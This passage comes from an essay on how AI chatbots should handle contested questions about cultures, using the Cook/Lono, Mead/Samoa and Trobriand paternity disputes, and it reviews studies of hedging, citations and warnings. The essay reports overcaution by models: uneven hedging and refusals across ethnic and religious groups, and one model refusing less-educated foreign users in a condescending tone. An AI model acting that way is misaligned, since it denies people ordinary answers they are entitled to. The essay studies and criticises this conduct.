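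Sahlins relied heavily on timing and ritual. Every year, during a festival called the Makahiki, Lono made a clockwise circuit of the island to collect offerings. Cook's ships arrived at about the season of the festival, sailed round the island in the same direction and stopped at the bay that was Lono's traditional home. At the temple of Hikiau, priests put Cook through a series of rites, the last of which was definitely associated with Lono. Whenever Cook came ashore, a priest walked ahead announcing "Orono" and ordering people to lie face down. David Samwell, who sailed with Cook, wrote in his journal that Hawaiians regarded the holder of this title "as partaking something of divinity".

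A group of Danish scholars argued that the festival Sahlins described took shape only after Cook's death. Sahlins (1989) answered them at length in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, and Borofsky thought the documents Sahlins assembled largely refuted the objection.

Obeyesekere was more suspicious of the documents. Since the Renaissance, explorers who often barely spoke the local language had reported that the people they met took them for gods, and he thought Cook's men and later writers had told the same story. He noted that the published accounts of the voyage sometimes differed from the journals written on board. A Hawaiian priest named Omiah was also called Lono, so the name hardly proved that its holder was a god. Obeyesekere also credited Hawaiians with what he called practical rationality, the ability to think through a problem by practical criteria. He thought they had political uses for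 a well-armed visitor, including a possible alliance against the neighbouring island of Maui.

Borofsky found serious problems with Obeyesekere's case. Sahlins and Obeyesekere agreed that the British never described people anywhere else in Polynesia taking Cook for a god. If the story had come from European vanity, the British should have told it about other stops too. People had prostrated themselves before Cook on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1778, and his men did not report that as worship of a god. Borofsky also accused Obeyesekere of quoting Sahlins and the sources out of context. He read 29 reviews and found that few of the reviewers had noticed the contradictions. Several scholars told him privately that they preferred Obeyesekere's argument because it suited present-day concerns about colonialism, even if he lacked the evidence.

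Much of the quarrel also depends on the English word "god", the usual translation of *akua*. The Hawaiian artist Herb Kawainui Kane, who commented on Borofsky's article, explained that an *akua* was a being of immense power within nature, and could be an invisible spirit or a living person. Some high chiefs counted as *akua*. Kane compared Cook's position to that of the pope, whom some Catholics may regard as a manifestation of Christ without supposing that he is Christ. On this account, "a chief named Lono" and "a manifestation of Lono" are much closer in meaning than they sound in English.

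### What being Sri Lankan gave Obeyesekere

Obeyesekere said that while he listened to Sahlins lecture on Cook, his mind wandered to Sri Lanka, and he began to suspect that Europeans had made up Cook's deification. In the book he suggested that coming from a country only recently free of colonial rule helped him understand what Hawaiians had faced. Many readers took this as a claim to speak for Hawaiians. He denied it in his reply to Borofsky, saying that his background gave him no "privileged access into Hawaiian culture".

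He seems to have been right about that. His knowledge of Sri Lanka gave him a good question and a useful comparison. He mentions that Sri Lankans treated a Portuguese captain-general like their own kings and high chiefs, whom they called *deviyo*, or "god". A scholar who knew of that case would naturally ask whether "Lono" was a similar honour. But only Hawaiian evidence could answer the question, and Sahlins had more of it. Obeyesekere came from a colonised country, so he was an insider to an experience of empire, but he was as much an outsider to the Hawaii of 1779 as Sahlins was.

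Kame‘eleihiwa (1994), a Hawaiian historian, made nearly the same judgement in *Book Review Forum*. She enjoyed Obeyesekere's attack on Sahlins and agreed that both Hawaiians and Sri Lankans had been condescended to. But she also wrote that Obeyesekere didn't know Hawaiian culture, couldn't speak the language and made the usual mistakes of a foreign scholar.

Her account doesn't fully match either man's. She thinks it very likely that the priests of Lono hailed Cook as some kind of manifestation of their god, because they stood to gain *mana*, or spiritual power. Kalani‘ōpu‘u was fighting on Maui in a season when Lono's priests forbade war, and a visit from Lono gave them a reason to demand his return. The king, the other chiefs and the priests of the war god Kū had no such motive, and she believes they treated Cook as a high chief. Borofsky similarly argued that the real disagreement in 1779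 was among Hawaiians, and that only European self-importance would make the British its main characters.

If a model had to defer to "the Hawaiians" of 1779, it would first have to choose between the priests and the royal court. Most of the people who prostrated themselves were commoners, and they left no account of their own.

Later Hawaiian writers don't settle the matter. Kane noticed a kind of amnesia about Cook in three of the earliest, Kelou Kamakau, David Malo and John Papa ‘Ī‘ī. Samuel Kamakau, another nineteenth-century historian, did write about the first encounter. According to Kame‘eleihiwa, he named several *akua* that people thought the strangers might be and recorded a priest's proposal to test them by offering them women. But by then American missionaries were teaching Hawaiian children from a history book that condemned Cook for letting people worship him, and Kane says that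 later Hawaiian authors repeated it. According to *Aloha, aloha* in the London Review of Books, Obeyesekere suspected that foreigners had foisted the myth on Hawaiians' memory. A Hawaiian author may therefore be repeating a missionary's claim, and the two should count as one report, like the encyclopaedia entries copied from Evans-Pritchard.

Present loyalties also affect what people say about the past. Borofsky reports that Kame‘eleihiwa had a higher opinion of Sahlins until he co-wrote a book that held Hawaiian chiefs as responsible as foreigners for the misery of commoners in the early nineteenth century. He also says she found Obeyesekere's views acceptable as long as he was attacking Sahlins. Obeyesekere protested that this made her sound irrational. He had a point, because her explanation of what the priests wanted should be judged on the evidence, whatever she thinks of Sahlins.

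Her testimony about what Cook's death means to her needs no support from the ship's journals. She writes that "the best part about Cook's visit is that we killed him", because the *mana* of his death now belongs to Hawaiians. She finds that useful when Māori question Hawaiians' willingness to confront colonisers. A historian could correct her about the events of 1779, but no foreign scholar is better placed to explain that meaning.

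### What Fa‘apua‘a Fa‘amū said

In the Hawaiian case, everyone who could have been asked was long dead, but in the Samoan case one of the people concerned was still alive, and her testimony made the dispute worse.

Margaret Mead arrived in American Samoa in 1925, aged 23, and spent about nine months there, mostly studying girls on the island of Ta‘ū. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she argued that they went through adolescence with much less turmoil than American girls did, partly because they could have love affairs before marriage without much guilt. The book became a bestseller. Derek Freeman, a New Zealander who had first lived in Samoa in the 1940s, attacked it in *Margaret Mead and Samoa* (1983), five years after her death. He described a strict and often violent society that prized virginity, above all in the *taupou*, a high-ranking young woman whose virginity brought honour to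 her village.

In 1987 a documentary crew filmed an interview with Fa‘apua‘a Fa‘amū, who was 86. She had been a *taupou* and a friend of Mead's, and she and another young woman, Fofoa, had travelled with Mead in 1926. She said that when Mead asked what they did at night, they pinched each other and told her they were out with boys. She said they were joking and that Samoan girls were "terrific liars". Freeman centred a second book, *The Fateful Hoaxing of Margaret Mead* (1999), on this interview and two later ones. He argued that Mead had believed the joke and based her whole picture of Samoan sexuality on it.

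What people say in an interview depends partly on who is asking. This applies even to what looked like the ideal case for deference, when an elderly Samoan woman corrected Margaret Mead. The man who interviewed her on film was a senior Samoan official and Fofoa's son. She had learned that Mead's book portrayed Samoan girls as promiscuous, and she was a Christian woman talking on camera about her own youth and his mother's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she would have described the conversation as a joke 95 per cent of the time if it was one, and 60 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The interview then multiplies the odds that it was a joke by about 1.6, which moves a reader from 50 per cent to 61. Anybody who treats the interview as decisive has to believe that the true figure is close to zero, not 60 per cent.

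The anthropologist Paul Shankman examined the transcripts of all three interviews, much of which Freeman had left unpublished. He concluded in a 2013 article that they didn't support the hoaxing story and that Fa‘apua‘a had not been Mead's informant on adolescent sex. Martin Orans had already read Mead's field notes for his book *Not Even Wrong* (1996). He found that she had gathered her information on sex from other people and knew that a *taupou* was supposed to be a virgin. Orans was also critical of Mead and thought her broadest claims were too vague to test. According to Mead's own table, roughly half of the 25 older girls she studied had had no sexual experience with boys, which is hard to reconcile with either a hoax or a society of free love.

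Fa‘apua‘a was a good witness to what she and Fofoa had said, but she couldn't know what Mead had written in her notebooks or which conversations the book relied on. She could tell the truth about the joke and still be wrong about its effect on the book, and Freeman's argument depended on that effect.

Mead and Freeman had also listened to different Samoans. Mead talked mostly to girls in the eastern islands in the 1920s, while Freeman spent his time mainly in the west decades later, where he held a chiefly title and heard a good deal from senior men. Chiefs and teenage girls would probably give different accounts of what girls did at night, so a model told to trust insiders could support either book.

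Samoans who read Mead's and Freeman's books were often unhappy with both. Many thought Mead had shamed their mothers and grandmothers, and many also disliked Freeman's long passages on rape and assault. In the title of his 1983 review of Freeman's book, the novelist Albert Wendt named three faces of Samoa: Mead's, Freeman's and his own. Readers like these are the best authorities on how it feels to have their grandmothers' love lives taught to students around the world, but those born after 1926 have no special knowledge of what happened on Ta‘ū that year.

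### Three rules for a model

Imagine that a user asks a chatbot whether Hawaiians thought Captain Cook was a god. The three views would have it do different things.

If the model follows the plain view, it should split the question into parts it can answer and give its confidence in each answer. A good response might say that priests at Kealakekua Bay almost certainly gave Cook the name Lono and ritual honours, that they probably presented him as some form of the god, and that the chiefs probably dealt with him as another chief.

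The rule fails when the disagreement is about concepts. *Different cultures, different rationalities?* (Lukes, 2012) connects the Cook dispute with an older argument over Evans-Pritchard's study of witchcraft among the Azande. In that argument, the philosopher Peter Winch denied that outsiders could judge such beliefs by their own standards of what is real. A model that says it is 70 per cent sure Hawaiians thought Cook was a "god" has already assumed the English meaning of "god". The rule also works badly when a model can't tell that a Hawaiian author was repeating a missionary textbook, because the model will be too confident. And in the Samoan case, an honest estimate of how many girls had lovers in 1926 would cover such a wide range that most users would learn little from it.

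Under the attribution view, the model should name the parties to the dispute, their evidence and their positions. This rule handles Fa‘apua‘a's testimony best, because a reader who learns that she was speaking 61 years later, to her friend's son, about a book that had embarrassed Samoans can judge her words sensibly.

But naming both sides may suggest that they are evenly matched. "Sahlins argued that Hawaiians took Captain Cook for their god Lono, and Obeyesekere argued that they didn't" is accurate, but it leaves out Borofsky's finding that one of them handled the sources much more carefully. Adding "American" and "Sri Lankan" would tell the reader each scholar's background, but it would also invite the reader to judge the arguments by nationality. It would also leave the impression that Hawaiians had no opinion. To avoid suggesting that the sides are evenly matched, the model has to say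 who has the better evidence, which requires the same judgement as answering plainly.

Under the insider-first view, the model would begin with Hawaiian writers. Relying on Kame‘eleihiwa would give the user an account about as good as any available, but relying on a nineteenth-century Hawaiian author who had learned history at a mission school might give them the missionaries' version. The rule provides no way to choose between the two. It also doesn't help with Samoa, where the insiders include the girls Mead knew, the chiefs Freeman knew, and Fa‘apua‘a at 24 and at 86.

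Its defenders could add that a model should prefer insiders who were closest to the events, had the least reason to distort the truth and didn't copy from one another. That is sound advice, but on questions of historical fact a calibrated model would already weigh all witnesses that way, including foreign ones.

The insider-first rule works better for the question of what Cook's death means to Hawaiians now, although the model still shouldn't write "Hawaiians believe". Kame‘eleihiwa glories in the killing and says most Hawaiians find Cook rather uninteresting. Kane thought that missionary schoolbooks had taught Hawaiians to be revolted by Cook, and he wanted people to understand both sides of the encounter. If a user asks about this, the model should give both views and name who holds each.

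## What caveats, attributions and refusals do to readers and to those described

All three views rest on assumptions about how people respond to what they read. The plain view assumes that users rely less on a claim marked "probably" than on one marked "certainly". Attribution is worth the extra words only if readers notice the name and date and, because of them, change what they believe or check the claim. People who want a community's own accounts first often expect outsiders' descriptions to affect how others see a people and how its members see themselves. Researchers have run many experiments on the first two assumptions, mostly with trivia, exam questions and medical advice.

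### Sounding certain

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, first had GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, prompting them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". GPT-4o was wrong in about 15 per cent of the answers it gave with strong certainty (11 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin). The smaller Llama model was wrong about half the time.

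They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw hard geography questions, half of them in English, with only the opening words of a model's answer. They had to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. On average, they relied on strongly worded answers 65 per cent of the time. Multiplying how often people relied on such answers by how often GPT-4o got them wrong gives the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway:

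*English: 0.66 × 0.11 = about 7 per cent*

*Japanese: 0.79 × 0.15 = about 12 per cent*

This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The participants couldn't tell the two apart because they never saw the answers, but someone who knows a little about the subject might notice a mistake.

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese. The extra hedging may therefore protect Japanese readers less than it should. A developer who decides how a model should express doubt in English can't assume that a translation will have the same effect.

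People relied most on answers with no marker of confidence or doubt, such as those beginning "The answer is". An unattributed generalisation like "The Nuer regard sacrifice as a ransom" has this form, so readers may take it as more certain than an answer that claims to be certain. The plain view therefore depends on models expressing doubt where they should, and training can discourage this. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced models' overconfidence to the training stage in which people rate their answers, and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

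Expressing doubt about an answer does lower readers' trust in it somewhat. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some of the answers were wrong, such as one that told people to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers also received 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected participants' judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did.

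The differences between types of label disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. But someone who asks a chatbot about a small community will seldom find out, so they may keep their first impression.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought a chatbot that gave a high score must already have checked its answer. If a chatbot puts "80 per cent" next to a cultural claim such as "Nuer dislike powerful men", a reader could also easily think that a survey had found that 80 per cent of Nuer do. A model should keep its confidence in a claim separate from the share of people the claim describes, for instance by saying that it is fairly sure most Nuer in the 1930s disliked powerful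 men.

### Names and links

The evidence on sources is mixed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without explanation, participants agreed with it 78 per cent of the time. Adding three links reduced this to 68 per cent. Links also raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 per cent, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases.

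The links were real and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could find that it contradicted the chatbot. A reader could likewise use a link to *Nuer Religion* to catch a chatbot's misreading of Evans-Pritchard, but not to catch Evans-Pritchard's own mistakes.

Links can also make people trust an answer more even if they don't read the links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how far they trusted the answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other participants' questions, although they trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones. The study counted holding the mouse over a citation number to see the address as checking, and participants did this for fewer than 10 per cent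 of the answers that had citations. By contrast, about 95 per cent of the 1,000 users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time.

Readers trusted five citations no more than one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes readers will give more weight to several independent sources, but it also suggests that citing five sources that all repeat Evans-Pritchard may mislead readers no more than citing one.

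Attribution in the text might work better than a link, because the reader doesn't have to open anything. "A missionary who had been there for two years wrote in 1891 that..." gives the reason for doubt in the sentence itself. Neither experiment tested this. A researcher could show people the same claim about marriage with no source, with an anthropologist's name, or with the name, date and length of stay, and ask how likely it is to be true today. If only the last version lowered people's estimates, a name alone would do little to make readers more cautious.

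### General warnings and particular doubts

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with AI errors and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. More specific information looked more promising. In another experiment, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

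Warnings may change readers' opinion of a chatbot without changing whether they believe what it tells them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a message, shown before people read any AI-generated information, that was designed to lower their trust in it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the message made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the misinformation they then read.

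*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 2,610 people who discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but were about as convinced that they were in the right. Flattery about a quarrel is very different from a claim about Melanesian idols, and may be harder to resist. Still, a banner about colonial sources could fail in the same way, making users trust the chatbot less without making them doubt what it told them about the idols.

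One experiment suggests that specific doubts do not always work better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered logic questions from a law school test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answers. Some saw a general reminder to verify the advice. Others saw red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The percentages below cover cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

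| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 66% | 44% |
| General reminder | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |

Only the general reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Neither method did so on a second task, estimating quantities such as the number of chickpeas. But highlighting improbable words is a poor way to express doubt about a claim, because a model may divide its probability between "cattle" and "oxen" when either would make the sentence true. Participants also answered only a few questions, so they had little time to start ignoring the reminder, as people who see one every day probably would.

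A hedge can also lower reliance without making anyone more accurate, as in an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In a hypothetical case, a model gives 100 answers about a small community, of which 70 are right, and readers accept 80 per cent of unhedged answers and 50 per cent of hedged ones.

| Answers the model hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
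|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 24 | 30% |
| All 100 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| 30 at random | 50 | 21 | 30% |
| 30, including 20 of the wrong ones | 53 | 18 | 25% |

When a model hedges every answer, readers accept fewer answers, but the ones they accept are no more reliable. Hedging selectively helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. On Kale's questions from Marathi news, models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, so hedges based on it would have been placed almost at random. For communities like Marathi speakers, a caveat on a specific answer may therefore be no more useful than a disclaimer on every answer.

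### Who gets the hedges

Defenders of equal treatment worry that models will hedge more about some peoples than others for no good reason. This is hard to test with questions about customs, because the evidence is thinner for some peoples. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and Rauh (2025) instead asked about human rights, which everyone has, so a lack of evidence about a group's culture can't justify hedging. They gave seven models 4,738 prompts covering 205 national and stateless ethnic groups. In four of the models, hedging or failing to affirm a right depended significantly on which group the prompt named. Conflict, statelessness and national income also had some influence, but less than the group's identity.

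Refusals are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on the request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for abusive text from an existing dataset and inserted the names of 41 groups in turn. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. Refusal was the right response to these abusive requests, so the lower rate left Taoists less protected. If people were asking what Muslims eat at a wedding, refusal would be the wrong response, and a high rate would be a fault.

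Models may stereotype some religions and refuse too many requests about others. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites an earlier study of six religions in which older models stereotyped Eastern religions, while refusals rose sharply for Judaism and Islam. Counting only stereotypes would make it seem that the models treated Jews and Muslims better.

The pattern also depends on the model and the task. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to play people of different nationalities and name the emotion an event would cause. They refused most often for the Asia-Pacific region, and Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Afghanistan were among the countries with a disproportionate share of refusals. Yet GPT-4o mini never refused. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found that refusals varied more with the type of request than with the group. Only some models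 show the unequal treatment, so a developer would have to test each new model on the kinds of question people ask it.

### When the user is a member

Models may also treat people differently depending on who asks. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus, a 2024 model, refused almost 11 per cent of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.6 per cent without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. In one refusal, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered questions for some users that it refused to answer for others, so it was not refusing for lack of knowledge.

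*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests that users who tell a chatbot they belong to the community they are asking about could get worse answers. Models gave more evasive replies when users stated a marginalised identity than when their dialect implied it. Nearly all the evasions were soft, such as asking the user to finish a prompt that was already complete. By contrast, *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that five models seldom refused people who asked for jokes about their own group.

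There is much less evidence about what members of a culture think of hedges and refusals. The closest studies concern style and fiction. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), some speakers of African American English thought a chatbot that used their dialect was stereotyping or mocking Black culture, while others said its language resonated with them. One of the writers in *Fabula* (2026), a project to build a storytelling tool, said that "someone from the culture itself" should evaluate its output. These people were reacting to text a model had written, and people who are refused an answer may object to different things.

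### A wrong answer or an empty one

A Nuer teenager who has grown up in Nebraska might ask a chatbot why her grandfather used to sacrifice oxen. She is asking because nobody has told her, so she may miss a mistake that an elder could spot. If the chatbot replies that the Nuer regard sacrifice as a ransom to God, she may repeat this as her own heritage, and a researcher who interviews her could then record it as an insider's account.

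A fluent answer may also stop her from asking anyone else, even if it is a stereotype and her aunt might have given a better one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants who got a wrong answer wanted to ask a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time when it came without an explanation or links, but only 28 per cent of the time when the chatbot explained it.

An empty answer can also do harm. If the chatbot says it can't discuss sacred traditions, she may conclude that her family's religion is shameful, or that nobody thought it worth writing down. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) cites research suggesting that subtle bias can sometimes do as much harm as open bias, or more. People can blame open prejudice on the person who shows it, but subtle bias can lead them to blame themselves. It is unclear whether a chatbot's polite evasions have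 this effect, but a developer shouldn't assume they are harmless.

The earlier comparison of models that abstain gave an empty answer a score of zero. If a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an empty one costs *e*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above:

*(c − e) ÷ (1 + c)*

Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two. If an empty answer loses nothing, the model needs to be at least 67 per cent sure before it answers. If an empty answer loses half a point, 50 per cent is enough. But a wrong answer probably harms the teenager more than a curious stranger, which raises the threshold again. If a wrong answer to her loses three and a half points and an empty one loses half a point, the threshold is 67 per cent, the same as for a stranger who loses nothing from an empty answer.

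The chatbot can often avoid the choice by giving a narrower answer that it is more sure of. It could tell her that in the 1930s an anthropologist heard one Nuer man defend his sacrifices as a ransom for his family's lives, and that other families may have seen it differently. It could add that her older relatives may know what her grandfather thought, which gives her something to ask them about. If a chatbot withholds an answer because a community restricts the knowledge, saying so also keeps a young member from taking the refusal as a judgement on her.

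### Repeated descriptions

Most of these experiments measure reactions to a few answers on a single occasion. They can't show whether a year of chatbot answers changes how outsiders see the Nuer, or how the Nuer see themselves. Wang and colleagues showed that models can describe groups as outsiders imagine them, but that doesn't show how such descriptions affect readers.

A longer experiment could measure the effect on outsiders. Researchers would randomly assign people who know little about the Nuer to six groups. Five groups would read a short chatbot answer about the Nuer every week for two months. The topics would be the same for all five, but each group would get a different version: plain, plain with a general warning about colonial sources, hedged claim by claim, attributed, or led by Nuer writers. The sixth group would read about something else. Two months after the last answer, the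 researchers would ask everyone which claims they believed, how strange Nuer life seemed, and what share of Nuer people would agree with various statements. A panel of Nuer people who disagreed with one another on some of these matters would help write the questions.

If defenders of plain answers are right, the general warning should make the Nuer seem stranger without making readers' beliefs about them more accurate. If Abu-Lughod was right about generalisation, readers of the plain version should think that nearly all Nuer agree with one another. If insiders' accounts correct outsiders' assumptions, the version led by Nuer writers should bring readers' estimates closest to what Nuer people say about themselves.

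The experiment would need a lot of readers. For the usual standards of statistical evidence, the number in each group is roughly:

*15.7 ÷ (size of the effect in standard deviations)²*

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15, which fits the formula. Six groups of that size would total 4,200 people, plus replacements for those who drop out over four months.

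Measuring the effect on members is harder. A study with two groups of 100 would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, and the largest effect of any label in Ibrahim and colleagues' study was 0.18. Researchers could instead ask young members to describe their heritage in their own words before and after a year of ordinary chatbot use, then use Wang and colleagues' measures to check whether the descriptions had moved closer to the model's. Members who rarely used chatbots would be an imperfect comparison group because they may differ in other ways, such as having more relatives nearby to ask.

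Assigning young people at random to read stereotypes about their own families would give clearer results, but it would risk causing the harm the researchers wanted to measure. A safer study would let everyone keep using their current chatbot and randomly offer half of them a version that also links to material the community has published about itself. The community should decide whether the study happens and who sees what the young people wrote.

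## One question answered under each view: conception in the Trobriand Islands

Until someone runs an experiment like that, a developer can compare the views by writing out the answer each one recommends. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Trobriand Islanders believe that a father plays no part in conceiving a child. Outsiders have argued about this for a century, so a model will have plenty of material to draw on, nearly all of it written by outsiders.

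### From Malinowski to Mosko

Malinowski gave his answer in *Baloma; The Spirits of the Dead in the Trobriand Islands* (1916), after ten months in and around the village of Omarakana. He wrote that a *baloma*, the spirit of a dead person, lives in Tuma, an underworld beneath an island of the same name, until it turns back into an infant and enters a woman of its own matrilineal group. He claimed that everybody in Kiriwina, the main island, knew this was the real cause of pregnancy. In their view, sex only opened the way. They said a virgin could not conceive, but they also told him of women who had children even though they were so ugly that no man would sleep with them.

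Malinowski later added that islanders believed a father moulds his child's features by living close to its mother, and so insisted that children look like their fathers. So "no part" is too strong even by his own account.

Malinowski did little to discourage that reading. In *The Father in Primitive Psychology* (1927), he titled a chapter "The ignorance of physiological paternity" and said he was convinced that such ignorance was an original feature of the primitive mind. A reviewer for The Spectator (1929) wrote that "we are told" the Trobriander is completely ignorant of the matter, but in the next sentence stated, without attribution, that the father "plays no actual part in the procreation of a child".

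Alex Rentoul, the magistrate whom Malinowski accused of a police-court view, objected in the journal *Man* in 1931. Islanders had told him that women could avoid pregnancy by expelling semen, which would be pointless if semen had nothing to do with babies. Malinowski replied scornfully in 1932. *Malinowski and Ignorance of Physiological Paternity* (Pulman 2004) argues that Malinowski could not accept contradiction on this point, and that the idea was already crucial to a book on Aboriginal families he published before he saw the Trobriands. Yet in a new foreword to *The Sexual Life of Savages* that same year, 1932, Malinowski conceded that islanders had some real knowledge, some gaps in it, and religious beliefs laid over both.

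Malinowski's complaint about the police court was reasonable, since people may tell a magistrate whatever suits them. But his own interviews had a similar problem. *Where are our ancestors?* (Jarillo, Darrah and colleagues, 2020) quotes a letter that the trader Billy Hancock sent him in September 1918, thirteen days after Malinowski left the islands. Hancock had asked several women about rebirth, and they denied it. They said a spirit grows old in Tuma, becomes young again and goes on living there. When he reminded them that they had told the Doctor otherwise, they replied that the Doctor had told them so, and "we were afraid to contradict him".

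Agreement given out of fear is not evidence. But the letter weakens the claim about rebirth much more than the claim about fathers, because the same women said that all babies come into existence in Tuma. Malinowski repeated in 1929 that everyone believed in rebirth.

Hiatt (1996) writes that British and American scholars were at war over Malinowski's claim by the late 1960s. The British anthropologist Edmund Leach started the dispute with "Virgin Birth" (1966). Christians who say that Jesus had no human father know how babies are made, and Leach thought statements about spirit children were doctrine of the same kind, which expressed how a child is related to its parents' kin. The American anthropologist Melford Spiro replied in 1968 that scholars should take people at their word unless they have evidence of another meaning. Leach's comparison also has an obvious weakness, because Christians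 consider the birth of Jesus a miraculous exception, whereas Malinowski's islanders were talking about all births.

In 1986 Delaney asked why paternity had fascinated theorists for so long. She argued that Trobriand ideas about procreation fit the islanders' wider view of the cosmos, and linked the more familiar idea of paternity to monotheism. If she is right, the user's question resembles the one about whether Cook was a "god", because anyone who asks about "playing a part" already assumes a theory of what fathers contribute.

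Annette Weiner, who began fieldwork in Kiriwina in 1971, wrote in 1976 that conception requires a spirit child to enter the woman, and that a husband helps the foetus grow by repeatedly sleeping with its mother. In a 1988 book she quietly changed part of this account, writing that the spirit child comes into being when an ageing spirit sheds its skin, and that the spirit itself lives on in Tuma, much as Hancock's women had said. She still found no disagreement that spirit children cause conception.

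The controversy continued after 2011, when the summary of Gunter Senft's *The Tuma underworld of love* described the book as "finally settling" it. In *Malinowski magical puzzles* (2014), Mosko pointed out that Malinowski attributed most magic to the power of words, but accepted that people used pregnancy spells to ask spirits to act. Mosko's *Ways of Baloma* (2017) treats conception as part of a cycle of sacrifices between the living and the dead, in which men's spells create life in a way that parallels childbirth. On this account, "virgin birth" is largely a product of Malinowski's imprecise description.

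### What Trobriand authors have written

Trobriand authors have published very little on whether conception needs a father. Linus Digim'Rina, the best-known Trobriand anthropologist, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Gardens of Basima* (1995), on land and mortuary feasts in another community. He co-wrote an encyclopaedia entry on Trobriand health, which Jarillo and colleagues credit as the only earlier work to mention Weiner's change of mind.

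Ignatius Ketobwau, a theologian from Kiriwina, comes closer. In *Tuma* (1997), he explains that a Trobriander's fathers are the mother's husband, her sisters' husbands and the members of the father's clan. Any other man who claims to be your father insults you, because his claim means he has had sex with your mother. This connects fatherhood with sex, but it doesn't show that islanders thought sex caused conception, since the fathers Malinowski described also slept with the mothers. Ketobwau was explaining why islanders found it hard to accept a foreign God as their Father.

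Trobrianders had more say in the two recent studies. Mosko lists four collaborators from Omarakana on his title page, including Pulayasi Daniel, the islands' paramount chief. In his preface, the chief vouches for the book on his own authority but admits that some people may not believe parts of it. According to the foreword, the book takes the viewpoint of a privileged, high-ranking group.

Jarillo's five Trobriand co-authors, all from the village of Yalumgwa, helped write a questionnaire and put it to 92 islanders from 42 villages. Asked whether the dead can be born again as real people, 62 per cent said no. Most of the others thought that only those who died as infants could return, and then very rarely, for instance when a childless woman's relatives ask a spirit to bring her a baby. Ninety per cent rejected the rebirth of adults. Only two people said without being asked that spirits leave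 Tuma to be reborn. Both were Western-educated chiefs who said they had read Malinowski, and they used the English word "reincarnation" although the interview was in the local language.

Women were much more likely than men to reject rebirth. The published percentages are confusing, but together with the test statistics they imply that 37 of the 45 women who gave an opinion rejected it, compared with 20 of the 45 men. Malinowski had relied almost entirely on men.

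None of the 19 questions was about fathers. The survey also can't show what islanders thought in 1915, although nearly every participant said their ancestors had believed the same. *Malinowski as ancestor*, a reply to the article, objects that the article overlooks Malinowski's own ideas about how beliefs vary and change. His 1916 essay does separate beliefs built into customs from specialists' theories and personal opinions, which seems inconsistent with his insistence that everybody knew the cause of pregnancy.

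### Four answers

The four answers below are illustrations written for this comparison, and no chatbot produced them. The first is confident and names nobody.

> Yes. Trobriand Islanders believe that fathers play no part in conception. A woman becomes pregnant when the spirit of a dead ancestor enters her body to be reborn.

A plain answer with stated confidence might be:

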